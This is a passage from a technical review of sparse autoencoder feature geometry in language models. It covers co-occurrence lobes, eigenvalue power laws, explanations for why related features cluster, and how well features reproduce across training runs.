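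They used the dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, which has an average of 41 active features per token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text with named subsets for different kinds of document. They took at most 1,024 tokens from each document and cut them into blocks of 256, which gives up to 200,000 blocks. A feature counted as active in a block if its strength exceeded 1 on at least one token. Two features co-occurred if both were active in the same block, even on different tokens. The co-occurrence counts therefore reflect a document's subject and style more than the meaning of any particular word.

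The next step turns these counts into a similarity between each pair of features. For features i and j, let m₁₁ be the number of blocks in which both are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only i or only j is. The phi coefficient is

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(i₁ i₀ j₁ j₀)

where i₁ and i₀ are the numbers of blocks in which i is active and inactive, and j₁ and j₀ are the same for j. Suppose each feature is active in 10 of 100 blocks and they are active together in 8. Then m₁₁ = 8, m₁₀ = m₀₁ = 2 and m₀₀ = 88, so

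φ = (8 × 88 − 2 × 2) / √(10 × 90 × 10 × 90) = 700/900 ≈ 0.78

Phi is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so it is 0 for features that fire independently, however often each one fires. Li and colleagues also tried four other measures. The table compares all five for the pair above and for two pairs of unrelated features, one rare and one common. The rare features are each active in 10 of 100 blocks and are both active in 1. The common features are each active in 90 and are both active in 81. Both overlaps are the size expected by chance.

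| Measure | Definition | Related pair | Unrelated, rare | Unrelated, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi coefficient | Correlation between the two features' activity | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity | Blocks with both, divided by blocks with at least one | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Dice coefficient | Twice the blocks with both, divided by the sum of the two features' counts | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
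| Overlap coefficient | Blocks with both, divided by the count of the rarer feature | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Simple matching | Share of blocks in which the two agree | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The Jaccard, Dice and overlap measures can score two unrelated common features as more similar than a related pair. Simple matching gives a high score to any two rare features, because both are usually inactive. The phi coefficient avoids both problems, which may be why it produced the lobes that best matched the decoder directions.

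Finally, the researchers applied spectral clustering to the similarities to form two groups, then three. The clustering did not use decoder directions, yet each resulting lobe appeared to occupy its own region on a t-SNE map of those directions.

With two groups, the dictionary split into roughly equal halves, one active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English half split into one lobe for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and another mainly for scientific papers. All five measures produced the code-and-mathematics lobe.

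To name the lobes, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each block. They then tallied these lobes by document type. This is a better way to choose names than looking at a few features from each lobe, because it uses thousands of blocks and labels that came with the text.

Some aspects of the lobes still reflect the method. Spectral clustering tends to favour groups of similar size, so the equal halves do not show that half the model's concepts concern code and mathematics. Which features appear together also depends on the mix of documents in the Pile. A collection of mostly novels and legal documents might have produced different lobes.

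### How closely do the lobes match the directions?

The map suggests that features in the same lobe have similar decoder directions. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways that don't use the map.

In the first test, they applied spectral clustering to the cosine similarities between decoder directions and compared the resulting groups with the lobes. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for identical groupings. The real score was 954 standard deviations above the mean score they got by repeatedly shuffling the labels of the direction-based groups.

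In the second test, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. On the remaining features, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each lobe, was 74 standard deviations above the result with random directions in place of the decoder directions.

Li and colleagues take these figures as clear proof that the lobes are real and "not a statistical fluke". The figures do rule out chance, but they give little information about how well lobes and directions match, because with thousands of features even a loose match is far outside the range produced by shuffled labels.

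The paper doesn't print the scores, but the axis of the 2024 version's chart for the first test ends at about 0.06, and the 954 standard deviations also imply a score of about 0.06. When N features are split into equal halves in two ways, the mutual information of shuffled labels has a standard deviation of about √2/(2N) in natural-log units. For N = 16,384, this is 0.000043. Dividing by the maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, gives 0.000062 on the adjusted scale, and 954 times that is 0.06.

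A score of 0.06 corresponds to two groupings that put about 64% of features on the same side, compared with 50% by chance. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, the same 64% would be about 3,800 standard deviations above chance, because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the number of features. Li and colleagues also tried larger numbers of groups, and the axis of that chart ends at about 0.2.

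The classifier did better. Its chart runs from 0.5, the score for guessing between two lobes, to about 0.8. A decoder direction therefore contains a good deal of information about a feature's lobe, but the lobes need not be separate lumps. They could differ only by a small shift along one direction. If features in each lobe vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.021, as random directions in 2,304 dimensions do, a shift of 0.035 is enough for 80% accuracy. The average cosine similarity between features would then be only about 0.0006 higher within a lobe than between lobes.

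The real lobes are probably more distinct than that, because they were visible on a t-SNE map, which depends on near neighbours. The researchers also found higher phi coefficients between features that were near neighbours by cosine similarity than between random pairs. This effect was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12.

The match is also a real finding, because the mathematics of an autoencoder doesn't require it. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity between two features' directions and the similarity between their activations can vary independently, even when the autoencoder reconstructs its input exactly.

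However, shuffled labels and random directions are weak null models. They don't reflect the activations the autoencoder was trained on, so almost any regularity in those activations would produce more structure than they show. For example, code may shift all activations in a common direction, which every feature that fires on code would then help reconstruct. A stricter null model would draw artificial directions with the same overall statistics as the activations.

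### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues asked whether the cloud of decoder directions is round, meaning that it spreads equally in every direction. They measured its variance along each principal axis. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

Even random directions don't give exactly equal eigenvalues, because the dictionary has a finite number of features. For N random directions in d dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the eigenvalues between (1 − √(d/N))² and (1 + √(d/N))² times their average. With 16,384 features and 2,304 dimensions, √(d/N) is 0.375, so they range from 0.39 to 1.89 times the average.

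The real eigenvalues varied much more. Sorted from largest to smallest, they roughly followed a power law, in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i raised to a negative exponent. Li and colleagues call the shape a "fractal cucumber" because it gets thinner from one axis to the next by the same rule. They estimated the exponent in each layer as the slope of the line relating the logarithm of the eigenvalue to the logarithm of its rank, using the 100 largest eigenvalues.

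| Layer | Slope | Largest eigenvalue divided by the 100th, on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | 3.0 |
| 12 | −0.47 | 8.7 |
| 24 | −0.25 | 3.2 |

For random directions, the ratio in the last column would be about 1.1, so the cloud is clearly not round in any of the three layers, though the departure is fairly mild. If the layer 12 slope held for all 2,304 axes, about 640 of them would contain half the variance, compared with 1,152 in a round cloud. The cosine similarity between two unrelated features would have a standard deviation of about 0.029 instead of 0.021, and a feature's nearest unrelated neighbour would typically have a cosine of about 0.11 instead of 0.08. The overall shape therefore falls far short of explaining neighbours with a cosine of 0.4.

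It isn't surprising that the cloud is not round. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) notes that researchers have observed such power laws in many neural networks, with much of the variance concentrated along a few directions. More informatively, Li and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the model's own activations fell much more slowly than those of the decoder directions. If that holds up, the cloud did not simply inherit its shape from the activations, and the autoencoder's training may have contributed to it.

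The researchers suggest that the slope may be steeper in the middle layers because these layers compress information into fewer directions, perhaps to represent abstract ideas more efficiently. They did not test this, and they say they have not explained why any of the structure forms.

They also measured where individual features lie relative to the axes of the activations. Let pᵢ be the i-th principal axis of the activations, counting from the one with the most variance, and n the number of axes. The score of a feature with decoder direction w is

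(1/n) Σ i (pᵢ·w)²

A direction spread evenly over all the axes scores about 0.5, and one along the first few axes scores close to 0. When the features are sorted by how often they fire, the scores dip in the last third, so the features there lean more towards the high-variance axes. The chart covers one dictionary for layer 12, but the others reportedly look similar.

### Are the middle layers more clustered?

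A cloud can be stretched without being lumpy, so Li and colleagues also measured lumpiness. Entropy is a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance matrix. They therefore estimated the entropy H of the distribution from which the features might have come, and defined the clustering entropy as

H_gauss − H

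where H_gauss is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance. The difference is 0 for a Gaussian cloud and grows as the features become more clustered. Before this calculation, they reduced the decoder directions to their 100 largest principal components.

The formula they print for the Gaussian is

H_gauss = (d/2)(1 + log 2π) + Σ log λᵢ

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues. The standard formula has ½ Σ log λᵢ as the second term. The printed version would be right if λᵢ were standard deviations, but the text calls them eigenvalues. The formula for H comes from the distances between each feature and its k-th nearest neighbour, and it also lacks a standard term, the logarithm of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1. That logarithm is about −91.

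Both omissions make the clustering entropy too low, so they would not make a Gaussian cloud look clustered. But the missing factor of ½ could distort a comparison between layers. If the power laws held for all 2,304 axes, it would lower the result by about 350 in layer 0 and about 320 in layer 12. The researchers' code may use the correct formulas.

The published interpretation also contradicts itself. The text describes the cloud as strongly clustered, "particularly in the middle layers", but according to the chart's caption, the middle layers have reduced clustering entropy, which by the definition above means less clustering. The two statements would agree if the chart showed H itself, because a lumpier cloud has a lower H. The contradiction appears in both the 2024 version and the journal version. Until someone recalculates the values, the paper is not good evidence for either trend.

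Anyone who does so should probably also apply the nearest-neighbour method to artificial Gaussian points, instead of comparing its result with a formula. Distances to neighbours are an unreliable guide to density with only 16,384 points in 100 dimensions. The method would make similar errors on the real and artificial points, and these would largely cancel when the two results are compared.

### Has anyone repeated the work?

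There is little replication so far. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the eigenvalue analysis on three TopK autoencoders that they trained on activations from the second layer of Gemma-2-2b. The autoencoders had about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 features. The eigenvalues again fell roughly as a power law, with slopes between −0.54 and −0.72. Straight-line fits on logarithmic scales explained about 92% of the variance.

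This supports the basic finding with a different autoencoder design and new training runs. It fits the trend across layers less well, because the activations came from an early layer, yet all three slopes are steeper than any of the three above. The two studies may not be comparable, since Li and colleagues fitted only the 100 largest eigenvalues. Including the smallest ones, which drop off sharply, would make the slope steeper. The slope could also depend on the autoencoder's design, and Peter and Søgaard used only one layer.

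They interpret the power law as a sign that a small number of features account for most of the variance. But the eigenvalues describe axes of the activation space, not individual features, so this doesn't follow. Even among the axes, the variance is only moderately concentrated, since with these slopes it would take roughly 270 to 530 of the 2,304 axes to reach half of it. Their other measurements are better evidence about features. The frequency with which a feature fires and its average squared strength both fell approximately as power laws, with slopes of about −1 to −1.3, and the rarest features fired even less often than the power law predicts.

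*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trains a single autoencoder on all the layers of a model at once, using another family of models, Pythia. The cosine similarities between its decoder directions were only slightly higher than those between random vectors, with a few more high values. An autoencoder shared between layers might well organise its features differently from one trained on a single layer, so this is not a direct test of the fractal cucumber.

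There appears to be no independent test of the lobes on another model or layer. The closest study for Llama-3.1-8B is a much smaller one in *Llama Scope* (2024), which started from a feature for historical events that harmed humanity and collected its nearest neighbours from three dictionaries. The 36 features all concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters and similar events. This is evidence that neighbourhoods like those in Claude 3 Sonnet also exist in another model, but a neighbourhood chosen for its theme can't show whether the whole dictionary has large regions.

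Other researchers have adopted grouping features by when they fire, without asking where the groups lie. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom clustered features by co-occurrence and found that some do not fire independently, so people may have to interpret them together. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that features that fire together form modules that influence the model's output. It examines only features that fire rarely. In preliminary experiments, removing features that fire often made the model's text incoherent.

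Retraining might also change the lobes. Paulo and Belrose (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that autoencoders that differ only in their random seed can learn quite different features. Repeating the lobe analysis on other layers would be easy, since Li and colleagues published their code and the Gemma Scope dictionaries are public.

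## Why do related features lie close together?

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, small networks with more concepts than dimensions spread the concepts out, for example as a pentagon, because concepts with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Bricken and colleagues call this "isotropic superposition" and write that it was "missing something crucial", since the features of their one-layer model clump together by subject. One possible cause of this clumping is the sparsity penalty, which can give features a shared component. Other possible causes are in the language model itself or in the text it processes.

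### Does a feature's position carry information?

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), a post by Jake Mendel of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that explaining the clumps requires a theory beyond superposition. Mendel imagines that sparse autoencoders work perfectly, with exact reconstructions and an accurate label for every feature. Someone who believed in superposition alone could then describe a model's activation space by listing the features, perhaps 100 million of them, and adding that each activation is a weighted sum of the active ones. They wouldn't need to explain why each feature points in its particular direction, because any set of nearly perpendicular directions would do.

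A colleague could use this description to build a copy of the space in which the same features fire on the same text but their directions are random. Mendel claims that the copy would contain less relevant information than the original and that a model could make less use of it. The decoder matrix would let the colleague restore the original directions, but it would not count as an explanation, because nobody understands what the arrangement of its numbers means.

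His evidence is the circles formed by days and months, the maps, and feature splitting. He argues that if the labels captured everything that mattered, a UMAP map of the features would be a random mess, but people can explore the real maps for hours. He also suspects that ordered shapes are common, and that researchers found circles first because they fit in two dimensions and are easy to see.

The circles are the strongest of these pieces of evidence, because a shared "weekday" component could make the seven days similar to one another but would not put them in order. The maps are weaker evidence, since UMAP can show apparent structure in random points and the sparsity penalty can turn perpendicular concepts into a cluster. The sparsity penalty also weakens the evidence from feature splitting for the same reason.

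The claim that a model could make less use of the copy is hard to test. The later layers of a trained model were trained on the original directions, so any rearrangement would disrupt them, even a rotation that loses no information. A fair test would require training new later layers on the copy and on the original, then comparing the results. The closest existing evidence is that moving an activation around the weekday circle changed Mistral's answers to calendar arithmetic problems.

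In the comments on Mendel's post, one of the researchers who found the circles wrote that interesting geometry "didn't seem ubiquitous", although their method may have missed some of it. Mendel had allowed that a more careful description might also list the correlations between features. Another reader objected that a full list would determine the whole arrangement, apart from a rotation of the entire space.

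That is true if "correlations" means the cosine similarities between directions, but it doesn't follow if the word means how often features fire together, which is a fact about the text. Whether co-occurrence in text determines the angles between directions is an empirical question. If it did, superposition and a table of co-occurrences would be enough to explain the geometry.

Mendel considers three possibilities. There may be no general account, only a separate explanation for each circle and cluster. A new principle might supplement superposition, such as a tree built from feature splitting, in which the distance between two features reflects how differently the rest of the network treats them. But a tree would not easily explain a circle. Or a new theory might replace superposition. He illustrates this with an imagined space in which the distance between two sentences always equals their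 difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. An autoencoder might well find a cluster for each, but the clusters would result from how the space is organised rather than being its building blocks.

### Similar effects on the output

Bricken and colleagues considered two explanations for the clumps and suspected the more important one was that neighbouring features affect the model's predictions in similar ways. For example, several features might fire on full stops, each in a different kind of text, but all of them should make tokens that start with a space and a capital letter more likely. If the model uses similar neurons to make that prediction, the features' directions will be similar.

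The base64 features for letters and digits fit this account. They promote nearly the same next tokens and lie close together, even though they fire mostly on different tokens. A theory based only on which features fire on the same token would not predict this, but one based on whole passages might, because letters and digits occur in the same base64 strings.

The account may also explain why a model would keep several close directions instead of merging them. In a one-layer model, each feature adds to the scores of possible next tokens. With one feature for "the" and another for physics, each token's score would be the sum of how well it follows "the" and how well it suits physics. A single feature for "the" in physics texts can make sharper predictions than that sum allows. Its direction would still resemble those of other "the" features, because they all mostly predict a noun phrase.

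However, features with similar effects don't need to have similar directions. An MLP layer projects its neurons down to a smaller space, so two different patterns of neurons can produce the same output. The explanation therefore also depends on the model reusing the same neurons, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

The effects are also hard to measure. Bricken and colleagues compared features from two separately trained one-layer models, including a pair that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. The activations of these two features had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the vocabulary had a negative correlation. Both features strongly raise the probability of the full stop that comes next. Their effects on every other token are small and seem to be noise, but together they outweigh the effect on the full stop in the correlation.

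The researchers therefore used a measure that multiplies a feature's strength on each token by its effect on the token that actually comes next. By this measure, features that fired on the same tokens also tended to help predict the same tokens. Because similar firing and similar effects usually occur together, it is difficult to tell which of them brings directions close. Features that fire in unrelated texts but favour the same next words would help show which one matters. In a model with many layers, researchers would also need to compare what the later layers do with each feature, because a feature in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet affects the output mostly through those layers.

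### Correlations in the text

The other explanation that Bricken and colleagues mention is that related features fire together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, worked out how this could pull directions together, using small networks for which they knew the true features. Each input f is a list of zeros and ones that records which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is much smaller than 10,000, and tries to rebuild it by minimising

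‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖²

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of word i, written wᵢ. (This network stands in for the language model and is not a sparse autoencoder, though it is also trained to rebuild its input.) Before the ReLU, the rebuilt value for word i is

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other words. The sum is the interference. In the older picture it is noise, which the network keeps small by spreading the directions out and removes with the ReLU and a negative bᵢ. But if word j usually appears alongside word i, its contribution pushes the rebuilt value the right way.

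The simplest case is two words that always appear together. The network can give both the same direction, with length 0.71, so that each word contributes 0.5 to its own value and 0.5 to the other's. Both values come out at exactly 1, and the squared weights sum to 1. Storing the words separately would take two dimensions, and the squared weights would sum to 2. But if one word ever appears alone, the network rebuilds both at 0.5, so its output is the same whichever word was present.

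Storing every word separately takes a total squared weight of about one per word, or 10,000 here. Projecting the words onto the m axes along which the data vary most takes only m, for example 200, so the difference grows with the vocabulary. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that developers also use for language models, therefore favours the solution in which related words share directions.

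Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, like the months, so that neighbours tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the older account. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension, and the structure disappeared.

They then used about 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, a UMAP map of the word directions showed clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. They also appeared with t-SNE and PaCMAP, and on a second collection of web text. UMAP doesn't reliably show how tight a cluster is, so the comparison between network sizes is rough.

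The months formed a circle here too. In the passages, "January" appears more often with "December" and "February" than with "August", and PCA on the raw word data gives a circle even without a network. The network's directions reproduced this circle and placed "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they appear with.

This weakens part of Mendel's case, because the order of the months can come from word statistics. Later experiments on weekdays also fit this explanation. GPT-2 small has a weekday circle but can hardly do calendar arithmetic, and the days in Llama-3.1-8B are seven separate points. Both findings would be expected if a model inherited the circle from its training text.

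The most worrying result for someone reading a feature map is that even the words the network rebuilt worst formed sensible clusters. Given "Beatles" alone, the network rebuilt it with almost no success. In real passages, it explained more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". The network places such a word near the words it usually appears with and largely infers it from them. A network with 200 dimensions could only partly recover many science words, but it still separated medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. A sensible cluster is therefore weak evidence that a model represents each of the concepts in it well.

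It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. The networks were trained to store which words were present, while a language model is trained to predict the next word. Prieto and colleagues also found the same clusters and circle in a small transformer, but they trained it to list the words seen so far. They also mapped the true directions directly, without using a sparse autoencoder to estimate them.

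The evidence from real models is mixed. In the discussion of Mendel's post, the researcher who worked on the circles reported that grouping features by how often they fire together gave no interesting clusters, but grouping them by cosine similarity did. The lobes in Gemma-2-2b loosely match the decoder directions. Co-occurrence seems to partly determine how close features lie.

Prieto and colleagues also produced ordered shapes with no correlations in the data. They trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to say in which compass direction one US city lies from another, showing each pair of inputs only once. The first network arranged the numbers in circles, and the second learned a map of the cities. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities left out of its fit with an R² of 0.98. The second network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only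 the directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

Here the task shaped the geometry. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement matches how its features co-occur. If it does, the arrangement probably comes from the text. If it doesn't, it may have formed because the model uses it to compute. The check is harder in a language model, where months co-occur in calendar order and are also used in calendar arithmetic.

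### Categories and hierarchies

Related concepts often belong to a hierarchy, as spaniels, dogs and animals do. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied how language models encode such hierarchies. They made the claims about polytopes and right angles that Golechha and colleagues disputed after getting similar results from random material.

Under a simple reading, children would cluster around their parent on a map even if the right angles were exact. Suppose each child concept is its parent plus a part of its own, equally long and at right angles to the parent. If the children's own parts are also perpendicular to each other, the cosine similarities are the same as in the absorption example, 0.71 between parent and child and 0.5 between two children. If there are three children and their own parts point from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners, the similarity between two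 children is 0.25.

A map therefore can't show whether a hierarchy comes from the model or from the autoencoder. The angles may not be comparable either. Park and colleagues had earlier proposed a special inner product for language models, and directions that are perpendicular under it need not be perpendicular under the ordinary cosine that feature maps use.

Because the evidence is in doubt, the geometry of hierarchies is for now more useful for describing what clusters might look like than for explaining why they exist.

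### Activations fill the space unevenly

Some closeness may have nothing to do with relations between particular features. Activations vary much more along some axes than along others, so even unrelated directions will tend to lean the same way. A covariance-matched null model allows for this. It draws artificial directions from a Gaussian that has the same covariance as the activations, then scales them to length 1. If the covariance matrix has eigenvalues λᵢ, the cosine similarity between two such directions has a variance of roughly

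Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)²

This is 1/d, the usual baseline, when all d eigenvalues are equal, and larger otherwise. Its inverse is the number of dimensions that the directions effectively fill.

An informal check on one autoencoder for MLP activations suggests how large the effect is. Among features that fired reasonably often, the cosine similarities had a variance of about 0.002, compared with 0.0005 for evenly spread directions, as if the features filled about 500 dimensions instead of 2,000. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that would raise the typical cosine of the nearest unrelated neighbour from about 0.09 to 0.17, still far below 0.4. The 0.17 is probably an overestimate, because any real clusters also increase the variance.

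The uneven shape of the cloud in Gemma-2-2b is also far from enough to explain why the closest neighbours are so close. Researchers have plotted the decoder directions of autoencoders from an early and a late layer of GPT-2 small against both kinds of random direction. That comparison was informal too, so it is unclear how much of the closeness in a typical dictionary exceeds what the stricter null model would predict.

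*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) illustrates how much the choice of baseline can matter, although it studies the effects of directions, not their closeness. The researchers pushed activations of GPT-2 small along various directions and measured how much the output changed. Earlier work had found that an autoencoder's reconstruction errors disrupted the output suspiciously strongly. Against a better baseline, which used the covariance of the activations, the errors no longer looked unusual. Feature directions changed the output more or less than this baseline, depending on the type of autoencoder and the number of features active per token.

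A covariance-matched null model can also be too strict. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the directions follow the main axes of the data because related words occur together, so the uneven shape is partly a product of meaning. If code and prose lie at opposite ends of one long axis, the null model will include that axis, and two code features will look no closer than chance. A neighbourhood tighter than the null model predicts must reflect something finer than the broad axes, but a neighbourhood can be meaningful without passing this test.

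### Does the structure belong to the model or the text?

A sparse autoencoder is trained only on activations, which depend on both the text and the model. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that correlations in the text could pass through the network and reappear as interesting features.

"Towards Monosemanticity" tested how much feature structure comes from the text alone by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in a trained one-layer model. Shuffling keeps the numbers in each matrix but destroys their arrangement. An autoencoder trained on the shuffled model found many features that fire on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as code, and the researchers could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than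 the distribution of tokens alone would.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the comparison to the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of each trained model and of three untrained or randomised versions:

- the model's original weights from before training;
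- random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained vectors for input and output tokens left in place.

As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

For each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels for 100 features and then used each label to judge whether the markers in a text were on the right tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

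Heap and colleagues found that features from trained and randomised models differed in how widely their activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it stayed low, so most features probably responded to only one or a few tokens.

Related features may lie close together partly because random layers preserve structure already in their input. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z contains a few active concepts and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs, on artificial data and word embeddings, that a random network with a nonlinear step can make its input look sparser. They did not settle which effect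 matters more in a transformer.

A large random matrix roughly preserves the angles between vectors, so if the token vectors already place related words close together, random layers will tend to keep them close. The version with trained token vectors could therefore produce a map with sensible neighbourhoods even though its layers had learned nothing. With random token vectors, related words would start at nearly right angles and could become close only where attention layers mix in the surrounding text. Heap and colleagues compared scores, not the angles between decoder directions, so this prediction remains untested.

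They do not claim that autoencoders miss what trained models learn. Their paper first circulated as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but its later title limits the claim to the metrics. They also cite a study of chess-playing models, where autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest this is because language is already sparse in a way that matches meaning. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and stands for a specific concept, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

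A feature can also come from the text used to train the autoencoder. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical language model trained without Wikipedia and an autoencoder trained on its activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The autoencoder would probably find a feature for Wikipedia's citation format, although the model has no direction dedicated to it. On a map, that feature might lie beside features for other citation styles.

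The post proposes a test in which someone receives five real features and five invented ones with similar properties, and has to tell them apart by examining the model without its training data. A similar test for closeness would map the features of Heap and colleagues' randomised models and have raters judge the neighbourhoods blind. If neighbourhoods made as much sense in a model with random layers and trained token vectors as in the fully trained model, most of the closeness would come from the token vectors. If they made sense only in the fully trained model, the closeness would come from the later layers.

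## Would another training run give the same map?

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so a second run on the same activations with a different seed can learn different decoder directions. A map of the second dictionary would then have different dots, even if UMAP started from the same positions both times. Most researchers who study this compare the two dictionaries feature by feature.

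### Matching features across runs

Feature 17 in one run has no special connection to feature 17 in another, because reordering an autoencoder's features doesn't change what it computes, as long as the encoder and decoder are reordered in the same way. Comparing two runs therefore has to start with deciding which features correspond.

The simplest method takes each feature in run A, finds its highest cosine similarity with any feature in run B, and averages the results. If both dictionaries have m features with decoder directions wᵢ and vⱼ, the mean best-match cosine is

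(1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, vⱼ)

Several features in run A can have the same best match in run B. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs the features one to one so that the total similarity is as large as possible. Suppose feature a₁ has cosine similarities of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.6 with b₂, and a₂ has similarities of 0.8 with b₁ and 0.3 with b₂. Both are closest to b₁, so the mean best-match similarity is 0.85. The one-to-one method pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, because their total of 1.4 is higher than the 1.2 from the other pairing. The average similarity is then 0.7.

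Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the one-to-one average to score a training method's consistency, with 1 meaning that two runs learned the same dictionary. The two matching methods usually agree on real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that switching between them left the set of matched features almost unchanged.

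Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. A match at 0.7 still leaves about half of a direction's squared length unexplained. In a stricter test, Paulo and Belrose match the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and call a feature shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Since maps normally use only decoder directions, some features that fail this test could still appear in the same place on both maps.

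### How many features come back?

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The runs shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

The exact percentages depend on the similarity threshold. The similarities fall into a high group and a low group, but the average similarity where the encoder and decoder matchings agree is 0.72, very close to the threshold.

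They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of lacking a counterpart in each comparison, only about 1% would have lacked one in all eight. So some features recur reliably across runs, while others are nearly unique to one run.

A feature that appears in only one run can still have a good label. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The feature it was paired with in the other run, at a similarity of 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words. Features that recurred in more runs had better labels on average, but a single map probably leaves out many features that a person could easily interpret.

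The agreement between runs also depends on several choices:

- Larger dictionaries agreed less.
- Runs with more active features per token also agreed less.
- Longer training increased agreement.
- Agreement was fairly constant across Pythia's middle layers, and lower in the early layers and the last one.
- In GPT-2 and SmolLM, autoencoders for MLP layers agreed more than those for the residual stream, but this was not true of Pythia.
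- Agreement was much lower for Llama 3 8B than for the smaller models, although its dictionary had the same number of features per dimension.

Features matched much more often across training runs in a very small dictionary. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained an autoencoder with just 15 features on whole sentences from a model's reasoning. Across five seeds, 93.3% of the features had a match above 0.7. With so few features, this autoencoder is more like a method for sorting sentences into types than like the dictionaries shown on feature maps.

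Agreement between training runs also depends on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty and mostly smaller dictionaries, found matches for 94% of features in GPT-2 small.

Song and colleagues, however, found TopK more consistent than the standard L1 design in the settings they chose. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes this conflict without trying to settle it. One suggested explanation is that the autoencoders had different numbers of dead features, which may stay close to their random starting directions and so rarely match anything in another run. The result would then depend on whether researchers count dead features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*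 (2026), for example, leaves out features whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less.

The largest comparison supports Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov and colleagues trained many autoencoders with 16,384 features on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. They chose one run as a reference and estimated each feature's reappearance probability:

p = (number of other runs with a matching feature) / (number of other runs)

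A match here requires a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and doesn't depend on the encoder. A feature counts as stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if p is at most 0.05.

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
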